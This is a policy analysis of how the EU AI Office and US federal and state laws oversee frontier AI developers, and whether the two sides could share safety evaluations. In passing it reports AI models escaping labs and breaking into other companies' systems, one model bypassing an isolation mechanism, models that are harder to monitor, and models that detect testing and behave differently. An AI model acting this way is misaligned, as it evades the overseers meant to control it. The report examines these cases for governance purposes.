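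The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) divides responsibility for risk inside a company into four roles: risk oversight, risk ownership, support and monitoring, and assurance. Companies must give the people in these roles enough staff, money, information and computing power. The report came out in October, over a year after the Code, and concentrates on how to divide the roles because that part of the Code needed the most clarification.

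OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and the French developer Mistral signed the Code in the summer of 2025. xAI signed only the safety chapter. Meta refused, arguing that the Code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act. No leading Chinese developer was on the first list of signatories. The European Commission wrote in 2026 that "most of the relevant providers" had signed.

A company that does not sign the code of practice has the same legal duties, but it must show compliance another way and can expect more questions from the AI Office. Signing does not guarantee safe conduct. *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (Borak, 2026) lists hacking incidents involving models from Anthropic and OpenAI, which both signed, and from Meta, the best-known company to refuse.

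### From a question to a fine

The AI Office prefers to start with informal talks, which it calls technical compliance dialogues. It held them throughout the first year and plans to continue. If the talks are not enough, it can now use formal powers. *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (Gao, 2026) matches these powers to the articles of the Act.

| Power | Article | What the Commission can do |
|---|---|---|
| Request for information | 91 | Demand documents and answers |
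| Evaluation | 92 | Test the model, itself or through outside experts |
| Measures | 93 | Require compliance or risk reduction; have the model restricted, withdrawn or recalled |
| Fine | 101 | Charge up to 3% of worldwide yearly turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

The €15 million maximum applies only to companies with a turnover below €500 million, so the large American developers face a maximum fine of 3% of turnover.

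Under the European Commission's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* (2026), in force since 10 August, the Commission can demand access to the source code, the model's weights (the numbers that training produces) and the computers that host it when it evaluates a model. This access can exceed what the developer's own employees have. If secrecy requires it, the Commission can tell the developer to switch off the logs that would record what the evaluators do. Before it appoints an outside expert, it must consider whether the expert has had contracts with developers in at least the previous 12 months.

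A fine takes longer because the Commission must first send the developer its preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a written reply. But in urgent cases it can order interim measures before opening proceedings, including keeping a model off the market, if there is prima facie evidence of a breach. This is probably the EU's strongest power over a dangerous release, because the Commission can use it without finishing an investigation.

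### The first requests

The AI Office most likely first used its powers on 24 August 2026, though sources disagree. Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents developers before the AI Office, gives that date in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* and quotes the letters' title, "Simple request for information". The date also fits an interview in Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*, published on 26 August, in which Henna Virkkunen said the Commission had used the powers that week. Huxiu's *欧盟首次对通用人工智能模型发出信息请求函，聚焦系统性风险* (2026), a Chinese legal commentary, gives 29 August, but mainly as the day Virkkunen confirmed the requests.

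More than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia had to explain to the Commission how they comply with the copyright rules, a figure Borak attributes to a Commission spokesman. The Commission picked companies that had not published the training summary or had ignored informal questions. Only some developers of the most advanced models also had to answer questions about security.

Virkkunen told Euractiv that the security questions were mainly about how companies stop people or an AI from stealing a model. The Commission also asked how much access companies give outside evaluators, what they do with the evaluators' recommendations, and how they monitor a model's use after release. A company that ignores a request can expect a second request and then a fine.

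The Commission did not name the recipients at first. In October, Virkkunen identified OpenAI and Anthropic and said that several Chinese companies had also received binding requests, according to Inside IT's *EU will von OpenAI und Anthropic Klarheit über KI-Risiken* (2026). American companies are therefore not the only targets, although the Trump administration describes the law as aimed at them.

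The questions about the summer's escapes followed in October. When the Commission pressed both companies for more information in November, it also asked, according to Uuk, about reports that new frontier models are becoming technically harder to monitor. This matters beyond the incidents because the evaluations in a Model Report are less useful if developers can no longer follow what a model is doing.

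By early December the Commission had still sent only requests for information, and it was assessing the replies.

### Does the Act cover a model under test?

The Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they go on the market. The Act also defines a "provider" as a company that places a model on the market. Huxiu's commentary argues that, together, these definitions mean the duties to evaluate, secure and report may not apply to a model that escapes from a laboratory before it goes on the market. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) raises the same doubt.

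The Commission could argue that the incidents were a failure of risk assessment during internal research. People familiar with the case told Bloomberg that this reading is possible, Stanciuc reports. The notification rule gives it some support, because a developer may have to notify the Commission before a model is finished. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) describes one of the two OpenAI models as the company's flagship, Sol. If Sol was already on sale in the EU when it escaped, the exemption for models not yet on the market would be hard to apply. The case for the exemption would be much stronger for a model that OpenAI had never released.

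Both companies did at least tell the Commission about the incidents before they became public, Commission officials told reporters, according to Foo (2026). Brando Benifei, who steered the AI Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the Hugging Face attack from a company blog post, Gao reports, but the officials were in a better position to know. His broader point, that the AI Office should find out more for itself, doesn't depend on which account is right.

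### Thirty-six people

Stan puts the AI Office's evaluation unit at 36 people. Pisonero Hernández, in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*, reports that Virkkunen told a member of the European Parliament that more than 40 of the office's more than 140 staff work in the AI safety unit. Most of those in the unit have technical backgrounds, according to her reply. The two counts may cover different posts or dates. By either count, the unit has little more than one person for each company that received a request in August.

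A scientific panel of 60 independent experts advises the AI Office, and Alessandro Abate, an Oxford computer scientist, is its lead scientific adviser. The European Commission has also invited bids for technical assistance on AI safety, including the evaluation of AI agents. The office can collect complaints with little effort, and now has channels for the public, whistleblowers and companies that build on another developer's model.

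The new powers also let the Commission demand access to models instead of depending on companies to volunteer it. Earlier in 2026, the Commission publicly thanked OpenAI for offering access to GPT-5.5 Cyber. The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI but needs OpenAI and Anthropic* cites this as proof that European regulators relied on what companies volunteered.

But testing a model is much harder than demanding its weights. An evaluator needs secure computers, a lot of computing power and people who know how to get the most out of the model, and developers release new models every few months. The civil society groups that wrote to EU leaders in November therefore asked for strict enforcement and for the EU to be able to check developers' claims, for example on compute and test results. They pointed out that the heaviest duties rest on what developers declare about themselves. They are probably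 right that this is the weakest point. For the next year or two, the office can realistically examine only a few models closely and will have to take most Model Reports largely on trust. A unit this small would gain a lot from being able to use tests that CAISI or another institute has already run.

### What the AI omnibus postponed

Parliament and the Council delayed another part of the Act just as the AI Office was getting its powers. The AI omnibus, an amending law in force since 27 July 2026, postponed the duties for "high-risk" AI systems, such as software that screens job applicants, by 16 months to 2 December 2027. It postponed the duties for high-risk AI built into regulated products, such as medical devices, by 12 months to 2 August 2028.

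The omnibus did not change the duties for general-purpose models or the August 2026 start of enforcement. *Digital Omnibus on AI*, an explainer from an independent information site, notes that the omnibus rolled back nothing already in force. The omnibus also added bans, in force since 2 December 2026, on AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or sexual images of people without their consent.

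Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) lists a larger enforcement role for the AI Office among the changes. The office now supervises AI systems that companies build on their own general-purpose models, such as OpenAI's ChatGPT, and systems built into the largest online platforms and search engines. A large American developer therefore deals with one EU authority for most of what it sells, while a European firm that builds a hiring tool on another company's model answers to a national authority.

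### Where the burden comes from

The usual complaint, made in Europe as well as the United States, is that the Act imposes costs on developers that their competitors elsewhere avoid. In July 2025, the heads of dozens of European companies, including Airbus, ASML and Mistral, asked the Commission to pause the Act for two years. Mistral also signed the Code of Practice that month. The omnibus later gave the companies much of what they wanted on high-risk systems but nothing on general-purpose models.

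Giambertoni's RAND study finds that the compliance burden comes from the combined effect of the GDPR, sector-specific rules and national policies, rather than from the AI Act. For example, a company selling medical AI in several EU countries would have to satisfy data protection authorities, medical device rules and national health systems even without the Act.

The finding is plausible, but RAND published the study in July 2026, before the high-risk duties had begun and before anyone could fine a developer over a general-purpose model. The study is therefore a good description of the burden so far, but weaker evidence about what companies will face after December 2027.

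The AI Act, rather than the GDPR, requires frontier developers to produce a framework and a Model Report, and exposes them to a possible fine of 3% of turnover. These rules apply to a small number of very large companies, and Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had each published a safety framework before the Act required one. Much of the added burden for these companies is probably paperwork, legal advice and delay rather than new safety research.

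If RAND is right, American negotiators who want to make it cheaper to do business in Europe are focusing on the wrong law. Weakening the AI Act would save the average company little, because the other rules would still apply.

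## What does the United States require of them?

No federal statute requires a developer to test a frontier model, show it to the government or hold back its release. The binding safety duties come from state laws. California's has applied since January 2026, and New York's takes effect on 1 January 2027. The federal government relies on voluntary arrangements with developers, but it also has export controls, which it used against Anthropic's newest models in June.

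| Arrangement | Start | Status for developers | Penalty for a breach |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI testing agreements | August 2024 | Voluntary | None |
| Executive order 14409 and its framework | June and August 2026 | Voluntary | None |
| White House accord | September 2026 | "Morally binding" | None |
| California's SB 53 | January 2026 | Binding | Up to $1 million per violation |
| New York's RAISE Act | January 2027 | Binding | Up to $1 million, then up to $3 million |

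### What a CAISI tester can see and do

CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing centre, has agreements with five developers. OpenAI and Anthropic signed in 2024 and have since renegotiated their terms. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI joined in May 2026. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, an announcement from CAISI's parent agency, reports that the centre had completed more than 40 evaluations by then, some of them on unreleased models.

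Developers often give CAISI a version of a model with reduced or removed safeguards, which will attempt tasks that the public version would refuse, such as writing malware. CAISI can then measure what the model can do rather than how well its refusals work. That matters because users keep finding ways around refusals, and anyone who stole the model could remove them altogether. The agreements also allow testing in classified settings, and experts from other departments can take part.

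CAISI can do little with a bad result except pass it on, because it has no statutory power to order a repair or delay a release. It also has no statutory power to demand a model, whereas the AI Office can compel access.

CAISI's director, Chris Fall, took the job in April and had resigned by July, according to Axios' *Trump AI security agency head resigns* (2026). The head of NIST took over as acting director. In June, administration officials told CAISI to pause its public reports on models, according to a Wall Street Journal story cited in Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*. Ted Budd, a Republican senator, asked the White House in a letter to let CAISI publish again. He said its reports on the Chinese developer DeepSeek had helped American businesses avoid insecure models, according to his office's *Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research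 on Frontier AI Models* (2026).

CAISI resumed work. The publications NIST lists include an assessment of GLM-5.3, a Chinese model released in August, and guidance on preparing for incidents during training and testing. The centre was renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI) after Trump told federal agencies in September to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence".

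### The June order and a framework nobody published

Trump signed executive order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026), on 2 June 2026. Under the order, several agencies develop classified tests of how well AI models can hack. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the US signals intelligence agency, then decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". A developer may ask whether an unfinished model qualifies. If it does, the developer may give the government access for up to 30 days before the model goes to "trusted partners". The developer and the government choose these partners together, and the partners get the model early so they can strengthen their defences.

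The order counts the days back from a model's release to trusted partners, so the government could see the model well over a month before the public does. Press accounts often shorten this to a 30-day review before public release. An earlier draft allowed up to 90 days, and some people in the industry wanted 14, according to the lobbying firm BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026).

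The order's threshold depends only on hacking ability, so it would not cover a model that could help someone make a pathogen but was mediocre at hacking. The order also states that it does not authorise any mandatory licence or pre-release approval.

Officials had 60 days to turn the order into a working framework. In July they were negotiating benchmarks, timelines and who would get access to new models at home and abroad, according to Financial Times reporting cited in *US in talks with AI companies over voluntary standards for new models* (Stan, 2026). On 3 August a White House official said the tests were final but gave no details of the metrics or of how results would be reported (Rozen, 2026, *US finalizes voluntary AI safety tests, White House official says*). The next day, more than a dozen companies went to the White House to review the framework. The administration had still not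 published it on 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*.

Outsiders therefore know about the contents only from leaks. Nolan (2026) reports in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy* that the framework covers closed models, whose weights the developer keeps to itself, if they are state of the art and pose a national security risk. One of Nolan's sources said officials had not clearly defined either condition. Developers submit a nearly finished model, and officials from several agencies examine it in a high-security environment. The company's own employees would have limited access during the review. This limit is surprisingly strong for a voluntary scheme, because it restricts what a company does with an unreleased model on its own premises.

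Open-weight models are outside the framework for now. OpenAI and Anthropic had jointly asked the administration to cover all highly capable models, open or closed, according to Axios' *Inside Europe's lessons on AI safety as U.S. rules loom*. The framework therefore omits the Chinese models that worry American officials most. CAISI can download and test those models without anyone's permission, but only once they are publicly available.

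Whether the framework is voluntary in practice is also debatable. In late June, OpenAI limited the first release of its GPT-5.6 models to a few trusted partners at the government's request, and officials approved access case by case. *白宫召集AI巨头闭门会，美版AI模型监管框架确定了？* (高, 2026), an article from the Chinese business outlet Yicai, quotes Jessica Ji, an analyst at Georgetown University, who calls the result a system of "soft compliance". Ji thinks a company cannot refuse once the White House decides that its model is a security risk. Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) similarly describes the order as voluntary "in form". If these readings are right, the government has more power over releases than the order gives it, and developers cannot know in advance when it will use that power.

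### The September accord

On 29 September, after OpenAI and Anthropic had disclosed that their models had broken into other companies' systems, Trump invited technology executives to lunch and reached a one-page agreement with them. It is popularly called the White House Accord on Super Intelligence and formally titled the "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities", according to Duball in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. The chief executives of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI signed it, as did OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Microsoft, which has a CAISI agreement, did not sign.

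Deutscher (2026), in *Prominent tech CEOs sign voluntary White House AI safety accord*, describes four layers of control:

- Internal controls should track what models can do in sensitive areas such as biology, check that they behave as intended and stop them from launching cyberattacks.
- A dedicated team should run those controls.
- An outside auditor, appointed by the company, should verify that they work.
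- An independent committee of the board should supervise the team, read the auditor's reports and see that the company fixes what the auditor finds.

The company itself, or someone under contract with it, does all the checking. Trump called the accord "morally binding", and *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summarises its terms as telling companies to police themselves. The signatories promised to meet regularly to set standards, and the quality of any audit will depend on those standards.

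In October Trump announced a Super Intelligence Force to carry out the accord, led by the Director of National Intelligence, Jay Clayton, who may let the industry set up its own self-regulatory organisation (Daws, 2026, *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force*). Clayton used to chair the Securities and Exchange Commission, which supervises a similar organisation for stockbrokers. But federal law requires most brokers to join that organisation and lets it fine or expel them. Without a similar law for AI, a company that disliked a ruling could leave.

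The accord may still have some indirect legal effect. The FTC can treat a broken public promise to consumers as deception, so a company that advertised independent audits and never held them would risk FTC action. Euronews' *Unlike the EU, Trump's new AI pact lets tech companies police themselves* (2026) contrasts the accord with the much stricter AI Act, under which the same companies face fines of up to 3% of turnover.

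### The two state laws

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, is the first American statute written for frontier models. It applies to developers that have trained a model with more than 10^26 FLOP, ten times the EU's threshold. Meta's largest Llama 3.1 model, trained with nearly 4 × 10^25 FLOP, is above the EU's threshold but below California's. The heaviest duties apply only to "large frontier developers", those that also have yearly revenue above $500 million.

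A large developer must publish a safety framework and follow it. The framework must explain how the company decides whether a model poses a catastrophic risk, how it reduces that risk, whether it uses outside evaluators and how it protects the model's weights from theft. The law defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. Only listed kinds of incident count, such as a model helping with a biological weapon, carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or evading its developer's control.

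Before releasing a new frontier model, a large developer must also publish a summary of its risk assessments. It must report critical safety incidents to the state's emergency services office, and it may not punish employees who warn the authorities of serious dangers. The state attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation. By comparison, the maximum fine under the AI Act for a company with a yearly turnover of $20 billion would be $600 million.

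SB 53 is weaker than the AI Act in most respects. It doesn't require companies to pass any test, and California officials can't use it to keep a model off the market. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a stricter bill, SB 1047, in 2024. But SB 53 is clearer than the AI Act about developers' internal use of models. Large developers must regularly send the state a summary of the catastrophic risks from that use, including the use of models they haven't released. It is uncertain how far the AI Act covers such use.

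New York's RAISE Act was tougher when the legislature passed it in June 2025. It would have banned the release of a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, with fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December only after legislators agreed to bring it close to SB 53. The agreed changes removed the ban, cut the maximum fines to $1 million and $3 million, and adopted California's revenue threshold. New York also created an office in its financial services department that can write rules and collect fees from the companies it oversees. California has no equivalent, so New York may end up with the more active regulator.

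Because the two laws are so similar, a developer can write one framework for both, and much of it can also serve as the Safety and Security Framework under the EU's Code of Practice. American and European documentation rules have moved closer without negotiation between the two governments, mostly because the legislators all started from what the leading companies were already publishing.

### Washington against the states

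The Trump administration and its allies in Congress have tried several times to override state AI laws. In 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that included a ten-year moratorium on enforcing these laws, but the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium. That December, Trump signed an order telling the Commerce Department to list burdensome state laws and the Justice Department to challenge such laws in court. The order also directed agencies to consider withholding some federal grants from states that kept them.

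A president cannot cancel a state law by executive order. A court could strike down SB 53 if it conflicted with a federal statute, but Congress has not passed one on frontier models. The more serious threat is probably a free speech claim that California may not force companies to publish their views on risk. The grant condition could work without a court ruling if a state decided that the money was worth more than the law.

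The companies disagree about what should replace the state laws. 高 reports that OpenAI wants one national standard. Its head of global affairs, Chris Lehane, proposed getting states such as California, New York and Illinois to adopt similar laws first, so that Congress could ratify what they had in common. Anthropic said it would oppose a federal override unless the federal law was at least as strong. Google proposed an industry-backed body under federal supervision to verify voluntary audits. Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia have jointly argued against early restrictions on open-weight models.

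### Who could stop a release under the bills in Congress?

A 2025 bill from Josh Hawley, a Republican senator, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, would assign the testing to the Department of Energy. A developer that refused to take part could not release its model and would owe at least $1 million for each day of violation. The department would have to prove only that the developer had not complied, not that the model was dangerous.

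*Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026) mentions a draft Great American AI Act from two House members, the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan. Trahan has also co-sponsored the bipartisan FRONTIER Act, which would put oversight under civilian control. Nolan quotes her reason, which is that decisions about AI should not be "buried inside the national security apparatus".

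Anthropic wrote a rival bill, which Politico published in October 2026 while the company was circulating it confidentially in Congress. The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026) reports that, under the bill, outside evaluators would test models without needing a licence, and the government could block a model only by showing a court that it posed an imminent catastrophic risk. Safety advocates called the bill weaker than the main one already before Congress.

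The word "imminent" sets a standard that is hard to meet, because a test before release can show that a model is able to help with an attack, but rarely that anyone is about to carry one out. A judge who applied the word strictly might never block anything. By comparison, the Commission can order interim measures on prima facie evidence that a developer has broken the AI Act, without going to court first. Still, Anthropic's wish to involve a judge is understandable, since a government department had forced its newest models offline four months earlier.

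The draft would also have overridden some state laws, even though Anthropic had publicly defended them. The company said the wording was "not precise enough" and that it would rewrite it.

In November its chief executive, Dario Amodei, went further in an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). He proposed mandatory risk assessments and outside testing, with evaluators working inside the laboratories. The government could block risky training, and a company would have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. These powers would apply earlier than a ban on release and would cover dangers inside the company. He does not want a general pause. Axios reported in *AI leaders beg* (2026) that David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, dismissed the plan as "regulatory capture", meaning rules that large companies promote to keep out smaller rivals.

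### What the new Democratic majorities can do

All these bills expire when the new Congress meets on 3 January 2027, and their sponsors will have to introduce them again. Democrats will then chair the committees that decide which bills get hearings and votes. They can keep an override of state laws off the agenda in both chambers, so Congress is less likely to override SB 53 and the RAISE Act than it was before the election.

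They can also investigate. Five Democratic senators wrote to the White House before the August meeting to ask what criteria it used to evaluate models, but they could not compel an answer. A committee chair can subpoena documents and company executives. The administration could still refuse to hand over classified tests or internal advice, and the information might no longer be useful by the time a court ruled.

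New safety duties are much harder. They would normally need Republican votes to end debate in the Senate, and then Trump's signature. They would probably have the best chance as part of the yearly defence bill or a spending bill, which a president is reluctant to veto over one clause. Democrats could use such a bill to give CAISI a legal basis and a larger budget, for example, since Budd and other Republicans have defended its work. Democrats cannot repeal the June order or stop Trump from using export controls without overriding a veto.

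### The case for voluntary standards

The administration's first argument is about innovation. The June order attributes American leadership in AI to the country's refusal to burden its developers, and the White House sees that lead as a matter of national security. In 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said that companies want a place to find out whether a model is safe, but added "we're not going to regulate it" (ETCentric's *Safety Institute Is Now Center for AI Standards and Innovation*).

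Voluntary arrangements are also fast. The White House took about two months to go from an order to a framework that the main companies accepted. The EU took more than five years to go from the Commission's first draft of the AI Act to enforcement against general-purpose models, and had to add rules for those models along the way. Officials can revise a voluntary test whenever models change, without waiting for legislators to amend a threshold in a statute.

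OpenAI's *A blueprint for a federal framework* argues that only the federal government has the classified intelligence, secure computers and weapons knowledge that the hardest evaluations need. Some of that work has to be secret, because attackers would learn what to look for from a published hacking test, and developers could train a model to pass it.

Developers may also show more to a tester who cannot fine them. In September 2025 OpenAI described how CAISI had found two flaws in ChatGPT Agent that together could have let an attacker take control of a user's session. OpenAI fixed them within one business day. Trump likewise called the September 2026 accord "a form of protection" (The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026)). According to Basu, the accord mentions future "laws or regulations", so it does not rule out stricter requirements.

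### The case against them

The most common objection is to the secrecy. Americans for Responsible Innovation, a group that wants enforceable federal rules, argued that a rulebook for protecting the public doesn't work if only the companies can read it. Adam Thierer of the free-market R Street Institute, who usually opposes AI regulation, also attacked the framework, calling it a "de facto licensing regime" that might prove more arbitrary than anything under Biden (Nolan). Smaller developers worry that customers may prefer models the government has examined, because only a handful of large companies were present when officials explained how to get examined.

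Critics also doubt that self-policing can catch the failures that prompted it. Deutscher notes that one of the OpenAI models behind the Hugging Face attack had bypassed an internal mechanism meant to isolate it from the web, and the accord's first layer consists of more internal mechanisms. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) argues that nobody should have to accept the results of AI on "institutional faith" when verifiable evidence could be required.

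Others question whether this administration can judge the companies fairly. The Brennan Center's *Trump's Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026) points to cuts at the agencies involved and the influence of outside interests. Brockman, who signed the accord for OpenAI, and his wife gave $25 million to a pro-Trump political committee in 2025. The Straits Times reported that 73% of respondents in a September 2026 Reuters/Ipsos poll worried that AI companies had not done enough to prevent serious harm.

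The ChatGPT Agent case gives the administration some support. But OpenAI had strong reasons to fix that security flaw, since the fix would take only a day of work and the flaw could have driven away customers. A developer would have less reason to act on a test result if doing so meant months of delay while its rivals kept releasing models. Even Amodei, who signed the accord, called it only "a start". Under the accord and CAISI's agreements, federal officials could do little in such a case except ask the company to wait.

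## Could one safety evaluation and one incident report serve both sides?

A developer can already reuse much of its safety testing in both the EU and California, because they want similar evidence and neither prescribes a particular test. But neither the EU nor the United States has to accept a result from the other's official testers. A single incident report would be easier to arrange, although the two sides define an incident very differently.

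### One model, two markets

A hypothetical American company with yearly revenue of $2 billion has signed the EU's Code of Practice. It has trained a model with 3 × 10^26 FLOP, above the thresholds in both the AI Act and California's SB 53, and wants to release the model in the US and the EU on the same day.

The table compares its duties. The European column follows the Code's text as reproduced in Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, and the Californian column follows the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025). The federal column describes voluntary practice under CAISI's agreements and the June executive order.

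| | EU Code of Practice | US federal practice | California's SB 53 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangers to assess | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear harm; cyberattacks; loss of control; harmful manipulation | Hacking under the June order; other security risks by agreement with CAISI | Weapons of the same four kinds; cyberattacks and serious crimes without human oversight; loss of control |
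| Who tests | Developer, normally with independent outside evaluators | CAISI and other agencies, if the developer agrees | Developer, which must disclose how far outsiders took part |
| What officials receive | Safety framework and full Model Report | Early access to the model, if the developer agrees | Summary of risks from internal use, normally every three months |
| What the public receives | Summaries, where they help to assess or reduce risk | Nothing required | Safety framework, and a report on each new model |
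| Who must hear of an incident | AI Office, and national authorities where applicable | Nobody | Office of Emergency Services |
| Deadline for telling them | 2, 5, 10 or 15 days, depending on the harm | None | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |

The company could run one set of tests for weapons, hacking and loss of control and use the results in both its European and Californian reports. It would make sense to write the European version, the Model Report, first because it needs far more detail. The Model Report must explain how the company ran and scored each relevant test and include at least five random samples of the model's inputs and outputs. California requires only summaries and accepts them as part of a longer document, such as the "system card" that most developers already publish.

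Most of the remaining differences add work but don't conflict, because a company can comply with both sets of rules by following the stricter one on each point. Only the EU requires companies to assess whether a model could enable harmful manipulation, such as distorting the beliefs of large populations. Only California requires them to publish the whole framework except trade secrets and other sensitive parts.

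The true conflicts are about secrecy. Under the Code, the AI Office is supposed to receive the Model Report without redactions, unless national security laws that apply to the company require them. This exception lets the company comply with American law, but it can also withhold important results from the EU. If a classified American test found that the model could break into power grids, the company might have to leave that result out, and the AI Office would judge the model without the best evidence.

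In a worse case, a company could be unable to obey both an EU order and a US one. The Commission can demand access to a model, and the US Commerce Department can forbid foreign nationals to use it, as it did with Anthropic's models in June.

### What would the two sides have to agree on?

Suppose CAISI tests the imaginary model's hacking ability and the AI Office wants to rely on the result. The two offices would first need a common threat model, meaning a description of who might attack, with what resources, and against what. The Code's threat model for the theft of model weights describes a group roughly comparable to ten experienced professionals who spend several months and up to €1 million on the operation. A model that adds little to such a group's abilities could still greatly help an amateur, so two tests that assume different attackers can reach opposite conclusions.

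European practice starts from such scenarios. Chris Canal, who heads the evaluation company EquiStamp and has advised the EU and British governments, told Axios that researchers begin with historical data on a threat such as biological weapons, then measure how much AI adds to what an attacker could do. Axios found that the US relies mainly on internal or industry standards. European officials cannot check whether the US hacking tests under the June order are based on the same attacker, because those tests are classified.

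The offices would also need to use the same test method. Suppose a model succeeds in 10% of its break-in attempts, and each attempt is independent. A tester who allows one attempt has a 10% chance of seeing a success, while one who allows 20 has about an 88% chance of seeing at least one (1 − 0.9^20). Tools, computing power and time per attempt also affect the result, so an agreement would have to cover these, the number of attempts and the scoring.

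Results also depend on how much access the tester has to the model. For monitoring after release, the Code requires companies to give some independent evaluators a model's most capable version, its version with the fewest safeguards, and its written reasoning where that exists. CAISI often gets a version with reduced safeguards, but under agreements it negotiates with each company. Two results are hard to compare if only one tester could read the model's reasoning.

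Classified results are harder to share. Under a 2007 agreement, the EU and the United States protect each other's classified information, but the agreement does not oblige either side to share any. The Code's list of test methods includes a partial solution, the "proxy evaluation", in which testers replace secret material with harmless tasks that need similar skills. CAISI could share the proxy test and its score, and say whether the classified test supported the same conclusion.

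Each side would also have to trust the other's testing body. The Code defines an independent evaluator as one with no financial, operational or management dependence on the developer. CAISI should meet that definition, but it also has orders to guard against burdensome foreign regulation, and administration officials paused its public reports in June. If the AI Office based a decision on CAISI's work, it would have to defend that decision in the EU's courts. American officials would want to know whether a small European unit can keep a developer's secrets.

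A testing body can also lose its competence quickly. Canal said that several British officials he worked with had left at short notice for jobs such as "a great position at OpenAI". An agreement would therefore need regular checks on each testing body.

A more modest arrangement is already possible. The Code requires developers to include available reports from independent evaluators who took part in their tests, as far as confidentiality allows. If CAISI took part and let the company share CAISI's findings, the AI Office could use them without a treaty. This would fall short of mutual recognition because the AI Office could still disregard the findings, but it could save that small office months of work.

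### Medicines took 21 years

Inspections of drug factories are probably the best precedent. In 1998 the two sides signed a mutual recognition agreement with an annex under which each would accept the other's inspections. They allowed three years to check that their inspectorates were equivalent. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) did not finish the checks, and the annex never took full effect.

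The second attempt went better. Congress gave the FDA clearer authority to rely on foreign inspections in 2012, and from 2014 FDA staff observed European inspectorates as they audited each other. A revised annex took effect in November 2017, initially covering eight EU countries. The FDA had recognised all 28 member states by July 2019, 21 years after the first signature.

Several things had changed since 1998. The FDA could now approve each country's inspectorate separately, so a weak one no longer held up the others. In August 2017 it also agreed to share full inspection reports, including trade secrets, with European authorities. Both sides wanted to send fewer inspectors to each other's mostly well-run factories and more to countries such as India and China. Each also kept the right to inspect a factory itself, which made the agreement less risky to sign.

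The two sides also had binding drug manufacturing standards that were already similar, and a failed inspection can keep a drug off either market. AI is different because a bad result from CAISI has no legal effect in the United States, so there is no American legal decision for which a European test could replace an American one. Until Congress made such a decision depend on test results, only the EU could give legal recognition to the other side's tests.

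The benefits would also be uneven. Both sides have drug factories, so accepting each other's inspections saved both of them travel. But nearly all leading Western AI developers are American, so the EU would mostly be accepting American results. American companies would benefit from repeating fewer tests, but the US government would gain less.

AI models also change faster than factories. A developer can alter a model's abilities within weeks by training it further or giving it new tools, and the Code then requires an updated Model Report. Some models can detect when they are being tested and may behave differently, so an evaluation may be a less reliable guide to later behavior than a factory inspection.

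Medicines took 21 years mostly because of one badly designed annex and a long pause after it failed, so AI wouldn't necessarily take as long, despite these differences. A first agreement on AI could cover one danger and two testing bodies.

### Why RAND recommends it in every scenario

The RAND study by Giambertoni examines which kinds of cooperation are worth the effort when nobody knows how AI will develop. It builds four scenarios from two uncertainties: whether most of the economic value ends up with general-purpose or specialised models, and how openly developers release their most advanced models.

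Three kinds of cooperation would benefit the United States only in some scenarios, so RAND advises governments to watch for two signs of which scenario is coming: the gap in test scores between proprietary and open models, and the difference in profit margins between general-purpose and specialised providers. Compatible evaluation and standards should benefit the United States in all four scenarios, so RAND recommends starting on them now.

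Shared evaluations and incident reports could serve both sides however the AI market develops. If a few companies keep the best general-purpose models closed, the EU and the United States will test the same handful of products. If the best models are open, anyone can download them and no government can recall them, so early warnings from the other side become more valuable. If specialised models are used most, a hospital in Lyon and one in Boston will both want evidence they can compare.

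But both of RAND's variables concern technology and markets. Neither covers trust between the two governments, and the lack of it is currently the main obstacle. The study is good evidence that common testing would be useful to the United States, but much weaker evidence that the two sides could agree on it.

### Would common tests lock in bad ones?

Critics of early harmonisation reasonably point out that the science of testing AI is young and that an international agreement is hard to change. The experts who led the drafting of the Code's safety chapter assumed its duties would apply to about 5 to 15 companies. When the Code came out in July 2025, they warned that the AI Act's compute threshold, which legislators had adopted only the year before, could cover hundreds of models within a few years. A specific hacking test would probably go out of date even sooner.

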